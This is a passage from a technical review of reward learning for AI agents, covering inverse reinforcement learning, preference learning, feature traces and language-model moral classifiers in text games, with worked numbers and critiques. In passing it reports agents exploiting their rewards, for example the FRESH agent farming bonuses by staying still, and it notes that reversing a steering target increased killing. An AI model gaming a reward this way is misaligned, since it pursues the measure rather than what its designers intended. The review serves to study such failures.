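This convenience keeps linear rewards in use in theoretical work. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023) adopts them as common practice in inverse reinforcement learning. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) estimate a reward from differences between the accumulated features of two trajectories. Their learner does not observe the true state and has to compute the features from its beliefs about it. The error in the estimated reward has three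 parts, none of which accounts for a value missing from the feature list. One part shrinks as people make more comparisons, one comes from the learner's imperfect model of the world, and one comes from the mathematical device that keeps the estimate stable.

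## Learning features and rewards from raw observations

If a value is missing from the feature list, more demonstrations or comparisons will not add it. Researchers have therefore tried to let robots learn features from data, or to do without a feature list. The result depends more on what the data cover when the designer supplies less structure.

### Building features from simpler ones

The most cautious approach keeps hand-made inputs but lets an algorithm combine them. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) start with many simple components, such as whether a car is in the middle lane. Their algorithm, FIRL, joins these components with "and" to make features. For the owner who minds the robot on her carpet only when its wheels are wet, FIRL can build the feature "wet and on the carpet" and give it its own weight.

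As Arora and Doshi describe it, FIRL begins with an empty feature list and a guess at the reward. It repeatedly adjusts the guess to fit the demonstrations and then fits the smallest possible regression tree to the adjusted guess. A regression tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that sorts states into groups with similar rewards, and each group supplies a new feature. In the wet robot example, the first question would be whether the robot is on the carpet, and the second would be whether its wheels are wet.

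Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway with two kinds of expert driver. The "lawful" expert does not speed in the right-hand lane, and the "outlaw" does not speed near police cars. These are the results for the lawful driver.

| Method | Actions mispredicted | Distance from the expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
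| Boosting, started from a speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| Linear maximum-margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random policy | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

The boosting method, which also constructs features, matched the expert's average speed exactly, but videos showed that it sometimes sped in the right-hand lane, so it had not learned what the demonstrations were meant to teach. According to Levine and colleagues, the many irrelevant components overwhelm methods that cannot select among them.

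FIRL does not reduce the computation needed for planning, because its optimisation considers the entire state space. Bobu and colleagues add that it is unsuited to continuous states and can express only rewards made of such conjunctions. FIRL also introduces a new ambiguity. Ten yes-or-no components allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conjunctions, since each component can be required, ruled out or ignored. Suppose the components for the vase room include rows and columns but not vases. FIRL could build "middle row and middle column", which explains the owner's detours until she moves the vase. Levine and colleagues say that a reward can transfer to any environment where its components are well defined. Rows and columns are well defined in every room, but this reward would protect the wrong square in any room where the vase is not in the middle.

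Later methods allow other combinations. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popovic and Koltun, 2011), the reward is a flexible function of given features, and the algorithm also estimates which features matter. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) generates candidate features as polynomials of the state variables. If x is a robot's position, the candidates include x and x², and matching the averages of both reproduces the mean and variance of the expert's positions. The algorithm then selects candidates by how their totals correlate with trajectory probabilities. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) builds a reward from a few nonlinear functions of the states in the expert's recordings. Polynomials suit positions and speeds, but a polynomial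 in pixel brightness would detect broken vases poorly.

### A neural network for the reward

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. The linear method adjusts its weights by comparing feature totals. The network version compares visits to each state:

gradient = Σₛ (demonstrated visits to s − expected visits to s) × ∂r(s)/∂θ,

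where θ now stands for all the weights of the network. Take the visitors of whom 5 per cent walk into the vase, while a model with no vase penalty predicts 80 per cent. The difference for the vase's square is 0.05 − 0.80 = −0.75, so training lowers the reward there. It also lowers the reward of other states that produce similar activity in the network. With hand-made features, the designer decides which states share a penalty. Here that depends on the network and its training data.

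When the states form a regular grid, a convolutional network can compute the reward of each square from a patch of the surrounding map, so nobody has to program features such as the distance to a wall. In tests where 30 per cent of the demonstrated actions were random, this method matched the best existing ones on a standard benchmark and beat them on a new benchmark where the features interacted in complicated ways.

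Wulfmeier and colleagues still ran value iteration over all states in every round of training, so planning took as much computation as before and their experiments were small. A year later, Finn, Levine and Abbeel wrote in *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) that researchers had applied neural rewards of this kind only to small, synthetic problems.

### Sampling routes instead of planning

Finn and colleagues wanted to learn from demonstrations on real robots, with continuous states and unknown dynamics. They use costs, which are negative rewards. Written with rewards, their model gives a route τ with return R(τ) the probability

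p(τ) = exp R(τ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp R over all possible routes. Computing Z exactly requires planning over the whole state space. Guided cost learning estimates it from sampled routes:

Z ≈ average of exp R(τ) / q(τ),

where q(τ) is the probability that the sampling policy takes route τ. Dividing by q corrects for the fact that the policy takes some routes more often than others.

In the vase room with no vase penalty, exp R is about 1,466 for the straight route and 367 for the detour. If these are the only two routes, Z is about 1,830 and the model predicts the straight route 80 per cent of the time. But if the sampling policy takes only the detour, the estimate of Z is 367 and the detour appears to have a probability of 1. The model then already seems a perfect fit for an owner who always takes the detour, so training does not lower the reward for breaking the vase. Exact planning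 did not have this error, which comes from failing to sample the shortcut.

To find such shortcuts, the method trains the sampling policy on the current reward. It improves the policy by one step, has the robot carry out some runs, and updates the reward using all the runs so far. In the vase room, the improved policy would soon try the straight route. The method would then lower that route's reward, because the route would appear among the samples but not in the demonstrations. Each candidate reward requires only one step of policy improvement instead of a full planning computation. The method also needs no transition table, because it fits simple linear models of the dynamics around recent runs.

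A flexible reward can also make training unstable. If the samples don't resemble the demonstrations, the network can keep raising the reward of the demonstrated routes without affecting the estimate of Z. Finn and colleagues found that the objective often grew without limit when they trained on small batches, so they added the demonstrations to the samples. Their method outperformed earlier ones in simulation, and a PR2 robot used it to learn to place a dish gently in a rack without hand-made cost features.

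Many rewards can fit the same set of demonstrations, and earlier methods used hand-made features to narrow the choice. One designer of a table tennis robot, for example, included the distance between the ball and the opponent's elbow. Finn and colleagues instead penalise implausible cost functions in two ways, one of which applies only to tasks with a fixed beginning and end, such as moving an object. They acknowledge that a few demonstrations may not determine a good cost for the whole state space, and suggest keeping the learned policy in such cases. The robot can then perform the task it learned, but it lacks a reward it could use in a new setting, such as another kitchen.

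*A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) explains that the ideal sampling policy produces the same distribution of runs as the demonstrator. Learning such a policy takes a lot of data. According to *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods with deep networks needed several long demonstrations and many rounds of sampling.

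### Rewards that hold when the dynamics change

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a network to distinguish demonstrations from the agent's own runs, while the agent learns to make its runs harder to distinguish. The method recovers the reward from this network. As in guided cost learning, the policy improves while the reward changes, so the method doesn't need to run a full planning computation for each reward.

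*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) warns that a learned reward can work in training but produce the wrong behaviour once the dynamics change. For example, a network might reward the robot for pressing "down" on its starting square, because the owner's detour begins that way. If a mechanic swaps the up and down controls, pressing "down" takes the robot towards the carpet. A reward for being on particular squares would still work, since the robot could learn to press "up" to reach the bare floor.

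*f-IRL* (2020) proposes a "disentangled" reward as the remedy, defined as a reward with the same optimal policy as the true one under every set of dynamics considered. The paper also proves that a reward with this property for all possible dynamics must depend on the state alone. Under certain conditions, its method recovers the true reward plus an unknown constant.

The constant does no harm if every run has the same length, but runs in the vase room end at the door. If C is added to the reward of every state, staying on the bare floor forever is worth 10C, while taking the detour to the door is worth 5.90 + 4.69C, so the robot never leaves if C is above about 1.11.

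Disentangling also deals only with changes in how actions lead to states. If a reward network has learned that one blue vase is valuable, changing the controls won't affect that, but the theorem doesn't determine what the network will output for a glass bowl.

### Teaching one feature at a time

A neural reward function has to learn which features matter and how to weight them at the same time. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) have people teach a missing feature separately. The robot starts with some known features. When somebody pushes its arm, it estimates β, which measures how well those features explain the push. If β is below a threshold, the robot asks to be taught a new feature.

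The person teaches a feature through feature traces, which are paths along which the feature's value steadily falls. To teach closeness to a laptop, she starts with the robot's hand above the laptop and guides it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She should do this in several directions and from different heights, because repeating the same trace adds no information.

Every state on a trace should have a higher feature value than every later state. A trace of 39 states, the average in the experiments, therefore gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs. The feature φ is a small neural network, and the probability that it ranks state s above state s′ is

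P(s ≻ s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′)).

Training minimises the sum of −log P over the ordered pairs. Because the ranking is probabilistic, a few pairs misordered by an unsteady hand do not ruin the learned feature.

If the robot learned only the order of states within each trace, it could give one trace feature values from 0.9 to 0.6 and another values from 0.4 to 0.1. It therefore also treats the starting states of any two traces as tied, meaning they have equal feature values, and does the same for their final states. Ten traces produce only 90 ties, compared with 7,410 ordered pairs, so Bobu and colleagues add extra copies of each tie and weight the ties ten times as heavily. Training the feature requires no planning because the loss involves only pairs of states.

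The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of 0, then returns to the push it could not explain. It compares the feature totals of its original path with those of the corrected path, adjusts the new weight accordingly and plans again.

An expert taught six features to a robot arm with seven joints. The features included keeping a cup upright, staying close to the table and keeping away from a person, especially from the front. Bobu and colleagues tested each feature on 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to teach the table and laptop features. After ten traces, the arm had learned only a rough outline of the most complex feature, which penalised moving above or between two objects.

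Bobu and colleagues then compared rewards built from taught features with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. The true reward gave equal weight to two features, one known and one missing, and no weight to keeping the cup upright. The network also received the known features and had more data, averaging 61 states per demonstration. In a further study, they had people teach all the relevant features from scratch. The table shows how close each reward came to the true one.

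| Features to teach | Who taught them | Result compared with the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| One | An expert on the real arm | Closer to the true reward (p < 0.0001) |
| One | 12 non-experts in a simulator | Closer to the true reward (p < 0.0001) |
| One to three, from scratch | An expert on the real arm | Closer overall (p < 0.0001), though the network eventually did well with a single feature |
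| One to three, from scratch | 12 non-experts in a simulator | No significant difference |

With one feature missing, the taught features gave better rewards at every amount of data, while the network did not improve steadily with more demonstrations. When people taught everything from scratch, the robot needed up to ten traces for each feature but only one to three demonstrations, while the network received up to thirty.

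The non-experts had to drag a simulated arm with a mouse because of the pandemic. The errors in their features were much closer to the expert's than to an untrained network's. The remaining difference from the expert was not significant (p = 0.096), but a study with twelve people could easily miss a moderate difference. The last row of the table suggests that small errors in several features can add up. That comparison was also unfair to the taught features, because all the network's data came from an expert using the real arm.

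All twelve participants had technical backgrounds, and the experimenters told them which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues therefore do not know whether people could teach a feature that they had only just noticed was missing. They also expect difficulty with abstract features, such as comfort, and discontinuous ones, such as constraints. A "broken vases" feature is discontinuous because it jumps from 0 to 1 with no states in between. To give a trace from high to low, a person would have to mend a broken vase. The person could teach distance from the vase instead, but then the robot would also avoid driving past it when that was safe.

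### Comparing short clips

Comparisons can train a whole reward as well as a single feature. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent and asked which behaviour was better. A neural network assigns a reward to each moment, and R is the sum over a clip. The model of the person's choice is

P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)),

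and the loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to her actual choice.

Suppose the network assigns a total reward of 7.29 to the straight route through the vase room and 5.90 to the detour. It then predicts a 20 per cent chance that the owner will prefer the detour. If she does, the loss is −log 0.20 = 1.6, and training raises the detour's total and lowers the straight route's. Once the detour leads by 2, the predicted chance is 88 per cent and the loss is 0.13.

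Each reward update thus requires summing the network's outputs for two clips, but no planning or transition probabilities. Deep reinforcement learning trains the policy on the changing reward while people compare new clips as the agent's behaviour develops. They judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions, and teaching a new behaviour took about an hour of human time. The 750 comparisons that Lindner and Shah cite for the running Cheetah came from this line of work. Developers later used the same loss to train reward models for chatbots, using pairs of answers instead of clips.

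A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, so a network with thousands of weights can fit 750 such choices in many ways. If every clip with a broken vase also shows the robot in the middle of the room, the network may penalise that location instead of the broken vase.

Mehta and Losey reduce the number of questions by having the robot generate alternatives. It slightly deforms a path that a person demonstrated or corrected, then trains a reward network to score the original path higher. This works if the deformed paths are worse. If the person considers two detours a few centimetres apart equally good, the robot will learn a preference that the person does not have. The robot then optimises a single path for the learned reward within its joint limits, which avoids further trial and error.

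### Feedback in image-based games

A person watching an agent can also judge individual moves. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) tested this in two Atari games, Bowling and Skiing, where each state consists of four consecutive greyscale images. A trainer watches recorded play and marks actions and states as good, bad or "not sure". A neural network learns to predict these marks in new states. The agent receives a bonus, added to the game's own reward, when it takes the action the network predicts is best or reaches a state predicted to be good.

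These games are hard for ordinary deep reinforcement learning because their rewards arrive late. In Skiing, for example, the player learns only at the end how many gates count. Before training the agents, the trainers gave 500 marks for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing, then gave more feedback every 30 games.

FRESH averaged 187 points in Bowling, 21 per cent more than a human expert, and matched the expert in Skiing. Double DQN, a standard deep Q-learning method, averaged 70.5 in Bowling. Deep-TAMER, which learns from human feedback and ignores the game's reward, had already reached about 180, so human feedback probably explains most of FRESH's gain over Double DQN in Bowling.

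A neural network makes a prediction even for images very unlike those it was trained on. FRESH therefore uses ten output branches for actions and ten for states, each trained on a different sample of the feedback, and withholds the bonus when the branches disagree too much. With only one branch, the average Bowling score fell below the human expert's and varied widely between runs. Feedback on actions alone worked nearly as well as feedback on both actions and states, but feedback on states alone was not enough.

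Some hand-made structure remained. Early in training, the agent could collect bonuses by staying in one place, so Xiao and colleagues added a penalty for when the image hardly changed. They also removed the score from the feedback network's input images, presumably to keep the network from using it as a cue. The method assumes that each state has exactly one best action, which also caused trouble in ethics shaping. Most importantly for human values, the games already had a correct reward, and the feedback only helped the agent earn it. The results therefore do not show that a few thousand marks could teach a value that the task reward omits.

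### What the data have to cover

The robot arm experiments show how raw inputs can mislead a feature network. A full description of the arm and the objects takes 97 numbers, including joint angles, coordinates and rotations. Many of these change together, and with only a few traces the network often relied on the wrong ones. Bobu and colleagues reduced the description to 36 numbers and trained each feature on either the 27 for positions or the 9 for orientation. An automatic procedure for choosing between the two sets was right about 85 per cent of the time. For the feature about two objects, only the nine coordinates of the robot's hand and the objects were relevant. When trained on just those, the network learned details that it had missed with all 27 position numbers.

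Choosing the inputs is also feature design, and it becomes harder as the description of the state grows. Bobu and colleagues had not extended their method to images, but they proposed compressing images first, for example with an autoencoder, or using techniques designed to find causes rather than correlations.

More data helps only if it separates what the person values from misleading cues that usually accompany it. Suppose a person makes 750 comparisons, and a misleading cue points to the same answer as the real feature in 99 per cent of them. Only seven or eight comparisons distinguish the two, and a few mistakes by the person could cancel them out. A hundred comparisons chosen to separate the vase from its usual position would be far more useful, but someone has to suspect that position is a misleading cue before choosing them.

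The generalisation tests described here involve fairly modest changes. Levine and colleagues filmed their drivers on a new stretch of the same kind of highway. Bobu and colleagues moved the laptop and tested new arm positions, but kept the same arm and kinds of object. Success in these tests supports using a learned reward in similar surroundings, but is little evidence that it would work in a different kind of home.

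A reward that predicts people's choices correctly doesn't necessarily produce a good policy. In the firefighter world of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, a reward that predicted most preferences still produced useless policies, probably because the agent sought out states that the fixed set of comparisons did not cover.

A programmer who can write a reliable count of broken vases still has good reason to do so, because the robot then does not have to learn that feature from demonstrations with vases in every position and light. Learning from raw observations is more useful for qualities that people recognise but cannot program, such as placing a dish gently. Designers can give a network both raw observations and known features, as Mehta and Losey suggest, but this does not guarantee good generalisation. In 2021 experiments by Bobu and colleagues, a network that received both still learned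 a worse reward than a robot whose teacher had concentrated on the missing feature.

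## Text as a common description of states and actions

A driving game, a kitchen and the vase room share hardly any useful features, but people can describe what happens in each in ordinary sentences. If an agent's possible actions come as text, one model of acceptable behaviour can rate both "I drive over the vase" and "I push the old man off the bridge" without anyone programming a new feature for either. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which replaces the hand-made list φ(s). Since "vase" and "bowl" appear in similar sentences, a penalty the model learns for breaking vases should also cover bowls.

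The training text can come from people who never saw the agent's environment, so this approach saves human input, though not planning or experience.

### Labels from a comic strip

In 2016, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed teaching values to artificial agents through stories, whose characters show what a society approves of. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) reports that agents in this line of work drew a reward signal from stories and learned to avoid breaking norms whenever possible. However, crowd workers had to write the stories, which was expensive.

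Frazier and colleagues therefore looked for existing stories that already carried moral labels. They chose *Goofus and Gallant*, a comic strip in an American children's magazine, in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. Sentences about Gallant count as normative (conforming to social norms) and those about Goofus as non-normative. They took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the names with pronouns and trained several classifiers on half of them. The best one, based on the language model BERT, labelled 90.8 per cent of the other half correctly. Twenty people who tried the same task got 81.8 per cent right.

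To find out whether the classifiers had learned more than the conventions of one comic, the researchers tested them on two other kinds of story. The column for the more common label is derived from their published precision and recall.

| Sentences | Share with the commoner label | Best accuracy without further training | Best accuracy after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto*, a handbook of story plots from the 1920s | 74% | 74.1% | 83.8% |
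| Plot summaries of science fiction series and films | 63% | 73.1% | 87.4% |

The best transferred classifier was 74 per cent accurate on *Plotto*, no better than a program that gave every sentence the same label. Some learning did transfer, since the classifier found about half of the sentences with the rarer label, and about half of those it picked out were correct, compared with a quarter for random picks. But the transfer was much weaker than the accuracy suggests. Without further training, the best language model also differed between domains. BERT did better on *Plotto* and XLNet on science fiction, where BERT reached only 65 per cent. Somebody with no labelled examples from the new domain could not have known which one to use.

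The test sentences were also the ones that were easier to label. Five crowd workers labelled each sentence, and Frazier and colleagues kept a *Plotto* sentence only if at least four of the workers agreed, and a science fiction sentence only if all five did. That left 555 of 900 *Plotto* sentences and 445 of 800 from science fiction. The classifier also labels each sentence without its context, so "he takes the money" gets the same label whether he is collecting his wages or robbing a till.

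### Three small text worlds

The comic-strip sentence classifier could not control an agent by itself. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) connected it to reinforcement learning in three small text games they created.

| World | Task | Conflict with social norms |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | Put on sports gear and attend the team meeting | None, since rude actions gain nothing and kind ones cost only time |
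| Superhero | Stop a bank robbery | Beating an informant and shooting the robbers is quicker than persuasion |
| Clerk | Find and stamp forms in a post office | Helping a customer or colleague forfeits the reward for a form |

To avoid choosing words that favoured their method, the researchers asked 50 crowd workers to describe how somebody in each role would carry out each action. Each action had three descriptions, and the game picked one at random whenever the action came up. Only the moral verdict depended on reading these descriptions. The agent recognised a state by the name of the room and the people and objects in view, and it chose from a list of permitted commands, so for the task itself these worlds were about as simple as a grid world.

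The classifier gives each description two numbers, N for normative and U for non-normative. One agent multiplied its task reward by N and another multiplied it by N − U. A third used policy shaping, which adjusts the choice of action instead of the reward. It multiplied its policy network's score for each action by N − U, then chose according to the new scores.

All the agents earned the maximum task reward in the first two worlds. In the superhero world, an agent without the classifier learned the violent shortcut. Both agents with multiplied rewards took the peaceful route almost every time, while the shaped agent favoured it less consistently. In the clerk world, the agents with multiplied rewards helped almost nobody. The shaped agent helped far more often but earned only about 40 per cent of the best task score.

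Al Nahian and colleagues think the moral reward was too small to make up for the lost forms. A simpler explanation is that the task and moral rewards were multiplied. Helping a customer earns no task reward, and zero times any moral score is zero, so these agents had nothing to gain from helping. Adding the two rewards, the usual method elsewhere in this field, would have avoided this problem.

The shaping formula also has a flaw, at least as printed. It multiplies the policy network's score for an action by the classifier's rating of that action, but the network's scores can be negative. Suppose two actions both have a score of −1, and the classifier rates one −0.5 and the other 0.5. Their new scores are 0.5 and −0.5, so the agent would prefer the action that the classifier rates as worse.

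The classifier's ratings were also odd. These are its average confidences for some of the actions.

| Action | Normative | Non-normative |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

Walking south scored worse than beating the informant. Some of this is due to the crowd workers' wording. The researchers tested its effect by training the agent with reward × (N − U) on one set of descriptions at a time, keeping the rooms, the rewards and the effects of every action the same. In the superhero world, two of the three sets produced an agent that strongly preferred peaceful actions, and the third produced one that mixed peaceful and violent actions.

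### Jiminy Cricket: moral labels in the source code

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) counted only 12 locations across these three worlds. The paper's own test consists of 25 commercial text adventures by Infocom, with 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects. Each game takes a person several hours to finish.

A group of computer science students learned the programming language Infocom used to write the games. Over six months they went through more than 400,000 lines of source code and marked every line where something morally relevant happens. Because each mark is attached to an event in the code, the game records a theft however the player phrased the command. Each mark records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder is a 3, theft a 2 and attempted theft a 1. The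 students marked an act if it was good or bad according to at least one of several ethical traditions. They marked an act as bad even if something else could outweigh its bad side, so the total includes some justified acts.

These marks let Hendrycks and colleagues check which actions the games reward. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral. One game gives points for killing a lizard in a gruesome way, and another gives none for helping an old man. An agent that learns only from the score therefore learns some cruel behaviour because the game's designers rewarded it.

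Marking the code was feature design on a very large scale, and it would be far too expensive to repeat for every environment. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore reserved the marks for evaluation. The agent's "conscience" was a language model called RoBERTa, which they had trained on a collection of short everyday situations with moral labels, none of them from the games. It reads a proposed command as a sentence, such as "I steal the lamp.", and returns a score f(a) for how immoral the action is. The agent, which learns a Q-value for each command, then chooses by the shaped value

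Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10 × 1[f(a) > τ],

where the last factor is 1 if the score exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Suppose stealing the lamp has a Q-value of 4.2 and asking for it has 3.8. If the classifier flags the theft, its shaped value is −5.8 and the agent asks. A penalty of 10 in effect bans the action.

The next table gives the total severity of harm to others in one run and the share of the remaining points that the agent earned. Each agent started at five different places in each game, from the beginning to 80 per cent of the way through.

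| Agent | Immorality | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among plausible commands | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Trained on the game's score | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| The same, with a reward penalty from the classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| The same, with Q-values shaped by the classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| The same, with a reward penalty from the true marks | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| The same, with Q-values shaped by the true marks | 0.13 | 3.52% |
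| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

The shaped agent's immorality is 39 per cent lower than that of the agent trained on the score alone. The text of *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* gives a 64 per cent reduction, which does not match the paper's tables. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, but *Starcross* and *Moonmist* account for about half of the total reduction.

Shaping worked better than a reward penalty because an action can still lead to more reward than a penalty of 0.5 takes away. The advantage of a reward penalty is that it is applied after the action, when the consequences are known. The shaped agent's classifier receives only the command, so it classifies "I pull the lever" the same way whether the lever opens a door or drops somebody into a pit.

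An agent given the true marks avoided nearly all harm and lost hardly any points. Most of the harm was therefore unnecessary, at least for agents that earn less than 4 per cent of the points. Avoiding harm might lose an agent more points in a complete game, as the experts' total of 14.12 suggests, but this is not known.

The gap between 1.90 and 0.13 is due to the classifier, which got only 63.4 per cent of the answers right on a hard set of everyday moral questions. A version trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is did worse overall, at 2.44, but better on the most serious acts. Even so, a classifier trained on everyday situations reduced harm in detective stories, fantasy quests and space adventures, with no new features. This is stronger evidence of generality than the three small worlds gave, although the agents had to learn each game separately.

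### Steering an agent that is already trained

In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI, a larger collection of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player chooses from a list of actions. Labels show whether an action involves wrongs such as deception or killing, whether it gains the player power and whether it makes other characters worse off.

Training an agent again each time its owner changes a value is slow. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, instead leave the trained agent as it is and adjust its choices while it plays. They trained one classifier for each type of behaviour. The agent's probabilities for the available actions and those derived from the classifier are then mixed by the formula

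π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_classifier(a),

where P_classifier is higher for actions that look harmless. Suppose the agent would kill a guard with probability 0.9 and sneak past him with probability 0.1, while the classifier's probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95. At α = 0.5, the agent sneaks past with a probability of 0.525. The owner can change α or switch to another classifier at any time.

This table gives points as a percentage of those available. The other columns are scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 100. The killing and deception columns each show agents steered away from that behavior.

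| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Trained with a penalty for predicted harm | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Steered while playing, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Steered while playing, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chooses by the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 30 | 34 |

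Steering substantially reduces a chosen type of violation, but it also removes most of the agent's skill. At α = 1 the classifier makes every choice, and the agent earns no more points than a random one. The older method, training with a penalty, gives a better trade-off between points and total violations. At α = 0.2, the steered agent commits as many violations as the agent trained with a penalty but earns only 19.2 per cent of the points, against 27.7. The advantage of steering is its flexibility, since the agent doesn't have to be retrained. That flexibility also allows steering to increase violations. When Mujtaba and colleagues reversed the target for the agent trained with a penalty, its killing score rose from 102 to 163.

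The claim that the method generalises across environments holds for the classifiers, which learned from other games and then rated actions in ten unfamiliar ones. However, all the games come from one collection and share a format and labelling scheme. The agents did not have to generalise, because each trained for 50,000 steps on the same game in which it was tested.

The classifiers found 90 per cent of the harmful actions on average, but also raised many false alarms. Killing is so rare in the games that, according to the published scores, only about one in nine actions flagged as killing was flagged correctly. For unfairness, the figure is about one in 75. Mujtaba and colleagues consider false alarms less dangerous than missed harms. That is probably true in a game, but each false alarm can steer the agent away from a harmless action it needs, which may partly explain the lost points.

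### Training a language model to follow one moral theory

A language model can also be the agent. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to decide dilemmas according to a particular moral theory. They used utilitarianism (doing the most good), deontology (following one's duties) and virtue ethics (acting as a person of good character would). In one dilemma, a soldier can kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again, or refuse. The data set labels killing him as the utilitarian choice and refusing as the choice under the other two theories.

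The dilemmas came from an existing collection of 680 on which human annotators had disagreed. For each theory, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the reasoning and picked one of the two actions. An and Du kept 171 dilemmas on which the theories differ, trained on 119 of them and tested on 50. During training, the model received 3 points for choosing the action that matched the theory, −1 for the other action and −3 for an unclear answer. It also received 0.3 for each of the theory's typical words in its reasoning, up to 2 points. An answer that chose the wrong action could therefore score at most 1, however many of those words it used.

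| Target theory | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

An and Du calculate these scores by measuring how often the model's choices match each theory, then applying a function that exaggerates the differences and makes the three scores add up to 1. A parameter called the temperature controls the amount of exaggeration. At a temperature of 0.1, for example, a model that matches utilitarianism in 80 per cent of cases and each of the other theories in 40 per cent would score 0.96 for utilitarianism. The gain of 0.757 for utilitarianism is a clear change in behaviour, but it does not mean that the model decides another 76 per cent of the dilemmas correctly.

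The test dilemmas in *MoralReason* are closer to the training dilemmas than the paper's label "out-of-distribution" suggests. They are new to the model, but they come from the same collection, offer two options in the same format and have labels from the same language model. *MoralReason* also takes its best scores from whichever point in training gave the highest result on the test dilemmas. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then got worse, so a developer without the test answers might have stopped at the wrong time. The result shows that a language model can extend a pattern from 119 dilemmas to 50 similar ones, but not that it would act as a utilitarian over a long series of moves, where it would have to notice the moral question by itself.

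### What one person means by "respect"

All these classifiers apply one standard to everyone. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, let people define a value for themselves in conversation. Their test world is a 6 by 6 grid divided into four orchards, each with its own owner. One owner, the main agent, moves around collecting apples and rubbish. The 21 participants had to teach a program what it means for this agent to be respectful.

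The program shows a participant a few varied runs and asks whether the agent behaved respectfully and why. A language model then guesses the rule behind the answers and suggests other things to consider, such as whether the agent takes apples from its neighbours. Finally, the program asks about a run for which its prediction is least certain. The conversation took 16 minutes on average. The resulting reward model is a long prompt containing a description of the world and the participant's answers. Given this prompt and a new run, a language model outputs 1 or 0.

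The participants mentioned twelve considerations between them. One participant cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, three used seven considerations each, and only two participants used the same set. A shared definition of respect would have suited few of them, as the results confirm. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for respectful and disrespectful runs, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

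| Reward model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model with the whole conversation | 68% |
| Language model with only the first explanations | 59% |
| Neural network trained on 30 of the participant's own labels | 59% |
| Neural network trained on everybody's labels | 48% |

Fifteen minutes of talk was more useful than thirty labels, which saves human effort. But 68 per cent is too low to train an agent safely, and the comparison covers only the labelling of recorded runs.

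Because the language model reads a whole run, it can apply rules about the past, such as reporting a broken vase before leaving, without an automaton to record what happened. But it needs the grid as text, so Blair and colleagues wrote a program that prints each step as rows of letters. When it applies, the program also prints a sentence above the rows noting that the main agent "is in the quadrant (orchard) that it owns", which is exactly what one participant cared about. The designers had put a hand-made feature into words, and a participant whose idea of respect depended on something the printout left out could not have taught that idea to the model.

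### Splitting a description into objects and attributes

A language model can make some of the choices about what to describe. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents StateFactory, which uses a language model to turn text into a list of objects with attributes such as location or temperature. It turns the goal into a similar list and updates both lists after every action. The reward is the similarity between the two lists. For each object in the goal, the program finds the best match in the current state and averages how well its attributes fit.

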